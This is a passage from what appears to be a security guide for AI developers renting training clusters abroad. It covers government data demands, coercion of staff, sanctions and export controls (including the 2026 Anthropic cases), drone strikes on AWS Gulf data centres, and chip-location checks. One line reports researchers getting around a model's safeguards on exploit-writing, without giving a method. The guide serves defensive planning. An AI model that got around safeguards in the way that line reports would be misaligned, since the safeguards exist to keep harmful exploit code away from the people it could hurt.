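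The duty to assist, as reproduced by GUARDINT, excuses operators from steps that are not reasonably practicable. An operator that has ignored a notice can't use this excuse, because the law treats it as if it had complied. But the duty to help with an equipment interference warrant is enforceable only against people in the UK. British courts can enforce a notice abroad when it concerns interception or communications data, but not when it concerns equipment interference. A provider with no staff or business in the UK could probably refuse to hand over weights.

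The best-known notice went to Apple. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the option for British users in February 2025 but could not say it had received a notice. The UK reportedly withdrew its first demand after American protests. According to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, the UK then issued a narrower demand covering only British users, which Apple also challenged.

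On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) confirmed that a notice exists, which officials had refused to do for almost two years. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes whether the act can be used to regulate the security services a company offers its customers, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). If Apple wins on this point, cloud providers will have a stronger case for offering encryption they can't undo. Until then, a developer should treat the unexplained withdrawal of a security feature as a possible sign of an order.

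### China and the United Arab Emirates

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is, as written, the broadest of these laws. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret any such work they learn about. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Neither article is limited to communications, so both plausibly cover model weights. Because of the secrecy duty, a provider would be unlikely to warn its customer.

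Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued that the law doesn't force companies to install back doors and doesn't bind their foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that legal limits mean little if a company can't enforce them in court against the security agencies. Jeremy Daum, the Yale specialist quoted earlier, has argued that the law's wording matters less than many people think, because the state has ample power over companies without that law. On either Clarke's or Daum's view, a developer should assume that a Chinese-owned provider would comply with an order from Beijing, even at a site outside China.

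The United Arab Emirates has become an important host for American AI companies. In May 2025 the local company G42 announced that it would build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Emirati prosecutors can search for evidence and order people to produce it, and this power isn't limited to communications. The state security agency operates under a 2003 law that, according to human rights groups, the government has never officially published. The country's data protection law offers little protection, because it covers only personal data and exempts data held by the security authorities.

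Abu Dhabi and Dubai also have financial free zones with their own commercial laws, based on or influenced by English law. A lease under those laws may give a developer a better court for a dispute over rent, but federal criminal law still applies inside the zones. Part of the relevant security law isn't officially public, so a developer can't find out exactly what a provider must hand over or may disclose, and should plan for a secret demand that includes weights.

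### Pressure without a court order

A government can also make a company comply by threatening its licence or its people. In August 2010 the Emirati telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services from 11 October, because their encrypted data went abroad, beyond its reach. BlackBerry's maker said it held no master key to its business customers' messages. Three days before the deadline the regulator said the services now complied with its rules, but neither side explained what had changed. Data centres depend on permits for power, construction and imported equipment, so a host government could threaten a provider similarly.

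Pressure on staff can work even faster. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. The Washington Post later reported that agents had gone to the Moscow home of Google's top local executive and given her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. The companies' good lawyers and ample money could not protect an employee in Moscow from arrest.

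Encryption doesn't necessarily protect staff from such pressure either. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice president, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not supplied messages in a drugs case. WhatsApp said it couldn't supply the messages because it didn't have them. Another judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day.

Governments can also pressure people through their families. Chinese authorities have detained relatives of Uyghur journalists who work in Washington for Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. A technician who lives safely in one country may likewise be vulnerable through parents in another. These cases concern apps, messages and news reports. There is no public case of a government using such threats to get model weights, but the same methods would work just as well on someone who can open a server.

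### A US provider in a leased building abroad

A hypothetical US developer rents a cluster from a US neocloud, which leases the building from a company in Abu Dhabi. Seventy-five people have unsupervised access, as in the earlier example of a shortened list. The 30 technicians, 10 repair contractors and 10 guards and cleaners live in the Emirates. The 12 control-plane engineers and 5 managers work in the United States, and the 8 support staff are in London to suit the time zones.

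| Government | Power over the provider | What it could plausibly demand | May the provider tell the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Incorporation, ownership, 17 people | Customer records; stored checkpoints, if a warrant covers them | Yes, unless a court forbids it |
| United Arab Emirates | Building, landlord, 50 people | Anything that may be evidence, including weights; access to the machines | Unclear, so assume not |
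| United Kingdom | 8 people who can control the cluster remotely | Help in getting into the machines, including for weights | Not without permission |

The British row is the easiest to miss, because the UK has no link to the developer, the owner or the site. The cluster comes under British law because the London team controls part of it. If the neocloud has no other British business, moving the team's eight jobs to the United States would take the cluster out of British jurisdiction. A hyperscaler would remain subject to British law because it also serves customers in the UK.

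The Emirati row is the most serious because the authorities there have power over two-thirds of the people on the list and can enter the building. Most workers in the country are foreigners whose right to stay depends on a residence permit, so officials can threaten a technician with deportation without bringing charges. Putting one of the developer's own employees in each pair of technicians works well against the provider's management but less well against the host government, which can give orders to both members of the pair. The employee might still manage to warn the developer, at some personal risk.

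The table also leaves out the technicians' home countries. If ten of them have close family in a country with a powerful intelligence service, the assessment should include that country's government, even though it has no legal claim on the provider. The developer can't reasonably exclude people for having relatives there, but it can make sure none of them ever works alone.

### What developer-held keys do and don't prevent

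Suppose this developer keeps a hundred checkpoints of 14 terabytes each in the provider's storage, and holds the keys on its own machine in the United States. A warrant served on the provider then yields 1,400 terabytes of unreadable files. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out about messaging services, a company can't hand over content that it can't decrypt. US investigators have to go to the developer instead, so they can't get the checkpoints without its knowledge. The developer can have its lawyers contest the demand, but it may still lose, so holding the keys doesn't shield it from its own government.

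They also help against a British notice, because the power to require the removal of encryption covers only protection applied by or for the operator, and the developer applied this encryption itself. The UK might try to treat the developer itself as an operator, particularly if the developer offers a messaging product to British users, but the notice would then go to the developer.

The keys give less protection in Abu Dhabi, because the weights are in use there. Officers could order technicians to attach equipment like that used in TEE.fail, the attack on protected processors described earlier. One server's memory might contain the key to a whole stored checkpoint. To limit the damage, the developer can divide each checkpoint into parts, encrypt each part with a different key and give each server only the key it needs. If 64 servers each hold an equal share of the 2 terabytes of weights,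 tapping one exposes about 31 gigabytes. Officers would have to tap all 64 to get the complete model, which would take longer and be harder to hide.

Encryption also leaves the provider's own records readable. The provider knows how many chips the developer rents, how much power they use, which engineers log in and when the training run restarts. A foreign intelligence service could use these records to estimate the size of the next model or to choose an engineer to recruit.

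A government could also order a company to weaken the protection itself. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on whether such orders are lawful. The equivalent for a training cluster would be an order requiring a chip maker to sign altered firmware that passes the developer's checks. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American companies, so the US government is best placed to try this. The developer could compare its firmware fingerprints with those on other customers' machines, which could reveal a version made for one cluster but not a version shipped to everyone.

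The developer should keep its key service, and everyone who can approve a release, outside the host country. A custodian who visits Abu Dhabi could face the same pressure as a technician who lives there, so custodians should hand over their approval rights before they travel. If each release needs two approvers and they are in different countries, neither country's police can reach both. The US government could still order the developer, as their employer, to instruct them both.

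## Judging who can cut the training off

A government can order a provider to hand over data, and it can also make the provider stop serving a customer. Encryption does not prevent this, because the provider can switch off the machines without reading the weights. Four kinds of legal power can have this effect.

Sanctions are the most direct way for a government to cut off training. Once a government puts a person or company on its sanctions list, businesses under its jurisdiction cannot legally serve them, and a provider that keeps the account open risks prosecution. Export controls require a licence to send certain technology abroad or share it with a foreigner. They can stop replacement chips from reaching a provider's site abroad, or make it illegal for the provider's foreign staff to access a model.

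Under a procurement blacklist, the government stops buying a developer's products and tells its contractors not to use them in government work. Training is at risk if a provider drops the developer to protect its own government sales. Emergency production powers can disrupt training even when officials have no dispute with the developer. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets a US president require companies to fill defence orders before others. A provider with such an order might have to take chips away from a training run.

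### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 16 February 2026 a senior official threatened a penalty that would make anyone doing business with the military cut ties with Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "we are going to make sure they pay a price".

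Eight days later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred those companies from renting computers to Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that the ban could be disastrous for Anthropic, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in it and also supplied the military.

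The two formal letters that Anthropic received on 4 March were narrower. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that they relied on different laws. One relied on section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, which deals with suppliers to national-security computer systems. The other relied on section 4713 of the law on public contracts, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts.

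Microsoft's lawyers reached much the same view. The company said it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and could "continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Google and Amazon made similar statements, and Amazon offered to help customers move their defence work to other models, according to Digital Today. None of the three announced a cut in the computing it rented to Anthropic.

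They also had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year. The Pentagon's main shared cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion in total through 2028, divided among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four have other government business too, so the contract's value understates what they could lose. A neocloud with one large defence customer might well have chosen differently. The law firm Willkie (2026) could not rule out the Pentagon threatening a similar designation against companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even outside government work.

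### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms.

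The most important part of the ruling for providers is the government's concession that it had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. However, Hegseth had never withdrawn the ban, and Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it by "quietly declining" to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. A provider would find it hard to prove that it had been denied a contract for this reason.

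The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the section 4713 case, sided with the government. MeriTalk reported that on 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI during an armed conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

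On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

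For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of defence contracts, while Lin's ruling removes the wider ban. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore keep renting computers to Anthropic. The dispute could still reduce the money available for training. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic also warns in its share prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

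### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to send that model or the more restricted Mythos 5 to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). A US company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow.

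Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that fast, so it disabled both models for everyone. This required its providers' help. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

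On 26 June Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind, but they usually stop a chip company from supplying particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, but Lutnick treated remote use of a model as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls lasted only 18 days, which is less time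 than a court case usually takes.

Lutnick's letter covered finished models. Mayer Brown warns that, read broadly, its reasoning could also require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure, inside or outside the United States. On a narrower reading, the government was concerned only about the models' ability to help with cyberattacks. That reading fits the complaint that led to the letter, but a model near the end of training may have the same ability.

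In the earlier example of a cluster in Abu Dhabi, 58 of the 75 people with unsupervised access work in the Emirates or London. If a similar letter covered the weights in training, the developer would need licences for nearly all of them. Replacing them with Americans wouldn't be enough, because the weights would still be abroad. The developer would probably have to stop the run and bring its checkpoints home. Bringing them home is legally simpler than moving them to a third country, since US rules treat a transfer from Abu Dhabi to, say, Canada as a re-export.

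Encryption could make stored copies easier to keep abroad. Since 2016, US rules have generally not treated strongly encrypted files as exports if nobody abroad has the keys, unless the files are stored in places such as China or Russia. The exception doesn't cover a running cluster, because its chips need decrypted weights. Lutnick's letter departed from a long-standing interpretation, so a developer should get legal advice before relying on the encryption exception.

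Keeping a cluster running would be easier in the United States, but perhaps still difficult. Export rules also cover foreigners inside the country, except permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. The developer would need a way to suspend covered foreigners' access within 90 minutes without stopping the run. If the rules covered 12 of the 30 technicians in the example, the remaining 18 could staff only one pair around the clock, with eight people to spare.

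### Microsoft's two disputed cut-offs

Two cases from 2025 show how sanctions can affect a cloud provider's customers. In February Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

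Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with the sanctioned official losing access. Both statements can be true, because the court kept its service while one of its officials lost his. Microsoft did not make clear who had closed the account. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

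The other case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and Teams accounts. Nayara said Microsoft gave no notice and cut it off from its own data, although it had paid for its licences. Nayara sued in Delhi on 28 July, and Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July. Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU but gave no detailed public explanation of the suspension.

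Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. A developer should therefore consider every large market the provider would be unwilling to lose, as well as its own government and the provider's. Both cases involved office software, so they are only indirect evidence about training clusters, but a provider could close a cluster account in much the same way.

### Whether governments should have this power

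The case for such powers is that a government may have few other ways to stop a dangerous training run quickly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that providers could help enforce rules on AI developers, because frontier training needs large amounts of computing power and providers control access to it. If officials had good evidence that a model in training could help someone build a biological weapon, the provider could stop the run without the developer's cooperation.

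The June controls come closest to this. There was a specific complaint about a dangerous ability, Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the concern in the public record, and Lutnick withdrew the controls after a review of the risks. But S&P Global (2026) reported that the export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it doesn't justify stopping Amazon from renting computers to Anthropic for unrelated work.

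Critics see the designation as political coercion, and much of the evidence supports them. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. The day after he signed the designation, one of his under-secretaries emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic was under pressure to remove two limits on how the military could use its model. A government that punishes a developer for keeping safeguards can make AI more dangerous, even if it calls the punishment a security measure. Just Security noted speculation that the June controls targeted Anthropic for the same reasons, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

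An emergency power has to be usable before a full hearing, which makes it easy to abuse. Published criteria, written evidence, prompt review and orders no wider than the danger would reduce that risk without making the power useless. Hegseth's ban met none of these conditions, and the June controls met at most one, prompt review. Courts may not make up for missing safeguards in time. One court blocked the contractor ban after 27 days, but the other refused to suspend the remaining designation.

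### Estimating how long a run would survive

A developer can estimate the damage from a cut-off before it happens. The recent cases give a rough idea of how long a cut-off might last.

| Measure | What it stopped or threatened | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions on Nayara | Microsoft email and Teams | 8 days | Microsoft restored service after a lawsuit |
| US export controls on two models | All access to both | 18 days | Commerce Department withdrew them |
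| Hegseth's ban on contractors | All business with Anthropic | 27 days | Court blocked it |
| Section 4713 designation | Use of Claude on defence contracts | Over 8 months | Still in force in November 2026 |

Suppose that a provider cuts off a hypothetical 100-day run, costing $1 billion, on day 40. The delay in days is

delay = W + L − R

where W is the wait for a full replacement cluster, L is the training lost since the last copy stored elsewhere, and R is the training done on smaller reserve capacity during the wait. L and R are measured in days at the original speed. If the wait is 60 days, a reserve one-fifth the size of the cluster that starts after three days can do 57 × 0.2, or about 11 days of training.

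| Preparation | Training lost | Done on reserve | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside copy | 40 days | 0 | 100 days |
| Weekly outside copy | Up to 7 days | 0 | Up to 67 days |
| Daily outside copy | Up to 1 day | 0 | Up to 61 days |
| Daily copy and a reserve | Up to 1 day | 11 days | Up to 50 days |

The outside copy is far better value than an idle reserve. Storing one 14-terabyte checkpoint costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, plus the cost of secure delivery. Keeping the reserve idle for the whole run would cost about $200 million. The developer could instead run interruptible experiments on those chips.

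If service returns after 18 days with the files intact, the delay is shorter than any in the table. The developer should therefore start looking for replacement chips at once, but keep its claim on the old cluster as long as it can.

The developer can't wait for a warning before copying a checkpoint. In 90 minutes, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can move 6.75 terabytes, less than half a checkpoint, and the limit on outgoing data recommended earlier would make the transfer far slower. The developer should therefore send copies out regularly on encrypted drives under guard, with the keys kept separately. Each copy is also a target for thieves, so the developer should delete old ones.

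To restart elsewhere, the developer needs more than the checkpoint:

- the training data and a record of how far the run has got through it
- the code, settings and finished software packages
- the encryption keys and the list of approved software versions
- email, login and contact details that don't depend on the provider

A petabyte of training data takes more than nine days to copy at 10 gigabits per second, so the developer should copy it before the run starts. It is also easy to forget that email may depend on the same provider. A developer that rents chips from Microsoft and also uses Outlook and Teams could lose its cluster and the tools it needs to organise a response at the same time.

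The copies should be held by a company, and preferably in a country, that the same order wouldn't reach. A European developer facing US sanctions might be able to resume on non-American machines at home. A US developer can't do this when its own government's order names it, as Lutnick's letter did. The copies then preserve the work until the order ends, but don't make it legal to continue training.

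A rehearsal gives better figures than a plan on paper:

1. Without warning, block a small team's access to the provider, leaving the real run alone.
2. Have the team restart from the outside copy on a few hundred chips from another supplier.
3. Check that the model's error continues along the same curve as in the original run.
4. Record the age of the copy, the time to the first training step and anything the team still needed from the provider.
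5. Fix the problems, put the measured times into the formula and repeat after any major change in the software.

The test should use the type of chip the developer would get in an emergency. Code written for Google's TPUs may need weeks of work before it runs well on Nvidia chips, and W should include that time.

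## Choosing where the hardware stands

Copies and spare capacity held elsewhere also help a developer whose cluster burns down. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and six months later Amazon announced that it could not recover some of its customers' data. A cluster's location also determines which officials can enter it, who is available to work there and how soon the site can get electricity.

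### What to ask about a site

A developer can compare sites on six points:

- exposure to attack: which hostile states or groups could reach the building, and whether military targets stand nearby
- risk of seizure: whether the host government could take the hardware, and whether a court could stop it
- alliances: which countries the host state depends on, and which it might share technology with
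- staff: how many people in the area could pass the vetting and do the work
- power: how much electricity the site can get, and when
- time to destroy keys: how long staff would have before intruders reached a running machine

A host country that relies on its alliance with the United States for defence has good reason not to seize American hardware, but the US bases on its territory make it a target for America's enemies.

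Distance from an enemy gives defenders more warning of an attack. A Shahed, the type of drone Iran used, flies at about 185 kilometres an hour and takes more than an hour to cover 250 kilometres, while a ballistic missile takes a few minutes. Distance is not complete protection, though. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that it had smuggled close to the bases in trucks.

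Destroying keys matters if soldiers or police are about to enter and the developer wants them to find only encrypted files. Overwriting a hundred checkpoints would take hours, whereas erasing a key takes less than a second. Staff also have to cut the power, because running machines hold decrypted weights in memory. The keys are safe if

d + a + e < r

where d is the time needed to notice the intruders, a the time to decide, e the time to erase the keys and cut the power, and r the time the intruders need to reach a running machine. If r is eight minutes and d and e are one minute each, six minutes remain for the decision. Two custodians in different countries might not both answer the phone in that time. Releasing a key should take two people, but one person on site should be able to destroy the local copies. A false alarm costs little, since the developer's key service elsewhere still has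 the originals. For a run costing $10 million a day, an hour's stoppage wastes about $420,000.

In many countries, destroying keys after officers arrive with a warrant is a crime. Staff are safer if the keys expire automatically every few minutes unless the developer's service renews them. But a network failure longer than the expiry time stops the run.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

After the war began in February 2026, Iran answered US and Israeli airstrikes by firing on Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). AWS confirmed the next day that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third centre, in Bahrain. It reported structural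 damage, disrupted power and "additional water damage" from putting out fires (Fortune, 2026). It expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one fire or power cut shouldn't affect two zones. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the strikes defeated this design by damaging several sites at once. On 24 March AWS said that drone attacks had disrupted its Bahrain service and that it was helping customers move elsewhere (*Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, Arab News, 2026). In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline.

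On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS stopped trying to recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, but it was still working on the other two UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that AWS promised its next Bahrain update for early 2027, so customers there face a gap of at least ten months. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that most had already restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

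A developer therefore needs to keep an outside copy where the same attacker can't reach it. AWS's Bahrain and UAE regions are in separate countries, yet a customer that used one to back up the other could have lost both copies. Restarting would be harder for a developer than for most of these customers, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips, while a bank can run its app on a few borrowed servers. A strike can also lead to theft, because firefighters and salvage crews enter a damaged building before anyone has vetted them. Encrypted drives are the main protection in that case.

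Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, Haranas reports. Muhammad Saad argues in the Responsible Statecraft essay that Washington turned the data centres into targets by running military work on the same cloud as Gulf banks. He cites reports that US forces used Claude, which runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran. Those reports don't show that the Gulf data centres did any of this work, and Iran was already attacking countries with US bases. Still, the Guard's statement suggests that a provider's military contracts can make its civilian buildings targets too. The Guard also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including the Emirati company G42.

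### Stargate UAE and the plan to spread out the campus

G42 leads the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. The first gigawatt is OpenAI and Oracle's $30 billion cluster, Stargate UAE. G42's controlling owner is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site's location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was right. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war.

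According to four of the six anonymous sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the UAE's single 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground and the most sensitive inside mountains. They also wanted drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase would continue on the original site with extra protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost.

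G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. It did not deny the redesign, and both accounts can be true if the changes mainly affect later phases. By 8 December, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). The buildings were entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, and preparations for the next phase had begun (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

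In 2025, the neocloud Nscale planned a site in northern Norway that would run 100,000 chips on 230 megawatts. At that ratio, the first two Abu Dhabi buildings could power about 87,000 chips, enough for a large training run.

Spreading out the campus would help inference much more than training. If five equal sites serve finished models and a strike destroys one, customers lose a fifth of the capacity. A training run that needs all five sites stops when any one of them fails. If each site has an independent 2% chance of being lost during the run, the chance of a stoppage rises from 2% with one site to 9.6% with five. Software that can continue the run without a missing site would reduce the damage. Without it, the safest plan is to keep each run on one of the dispersed sites.

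Putting a data center underground protects its chips from drones, but the power lines and much of the cooling equipment stay on the surface. Power failures and water caused part of the damage at AWS, so backup systems may matter as much as a concrete shelter.

### What the US requires of data centres abroad

The US can decide which foreign sites get advanced chips, because exporters need a licence to send them to many countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Norway, could import chips almost freely, while China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes could get essentially none. Most other countries, including the UAE, faced national limits of about 50,000 advanced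 chips through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies.

An American cloud company seeking general approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. Under that limit, a company with a million chips could have put up to 70,000 in the UAE. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would hold about 435,000 at the Norwegian ratio of chips to power. Approved companies also had to meet standards for building, network and staff security. The rule also restricted exports of the largest closed models' weights.

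The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It objected to the burden on companies and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Since then it has relied largely on deals with individual governments and companies.

The UAE deal came two days later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States and says it is part of a new agreement between the two governments. American companies were to run the data centres. The UAE promised stronger protection against the diversion of US technology and agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as its own. Saad writes that G42 and Humain,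 a Saudi state-backed AI company, also had to phase out Huawei equipment to get chips.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. It published few details of the requirements. At the Norwegian ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts, so the chips approved for G42 would not be enough to fill the first two buildings.

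These terms are mainly meant to keep American technology away from China. They do much less to protect a developer from the UAE's own government, which hosts the hardware and is closely tied to the landlord through Sheikh Tahnoun. The developer has to arrange that protection itself.

### Checking where a chip is

Congress may soon require that the location of exported chips be verified. In early December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Bloomberg report. Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days.

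The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's declaration or a signal from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. He argues that they should be unannounced, because a smuggler who knows the date can arrange what the inspectors see. The objection is sound, although the department could still choose surprise visits.

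With a signal, or ping, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and returns it. Data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds must come from within

distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Dubai within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 6,400 kilometres away, would take at least 64 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, because no signal travels faster than light. This location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from a device near the server, which is another reason to take physical attacks on chips seriously.

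In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so this is second-hand evidence from a supporter. Protecting the keys and placing enough trusted servers are harder problems than the ping, which relies on simple physics.

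A developer could use the same test before releasing keys to a cluster. It would show that the chips were still in the right area, though not that they were in the right building.

Location checks can't reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet without moving any of them. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department control this kind of remote use, but the act is not one of the three bills in Bloomberg's report.

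### The argument over building in partner countries

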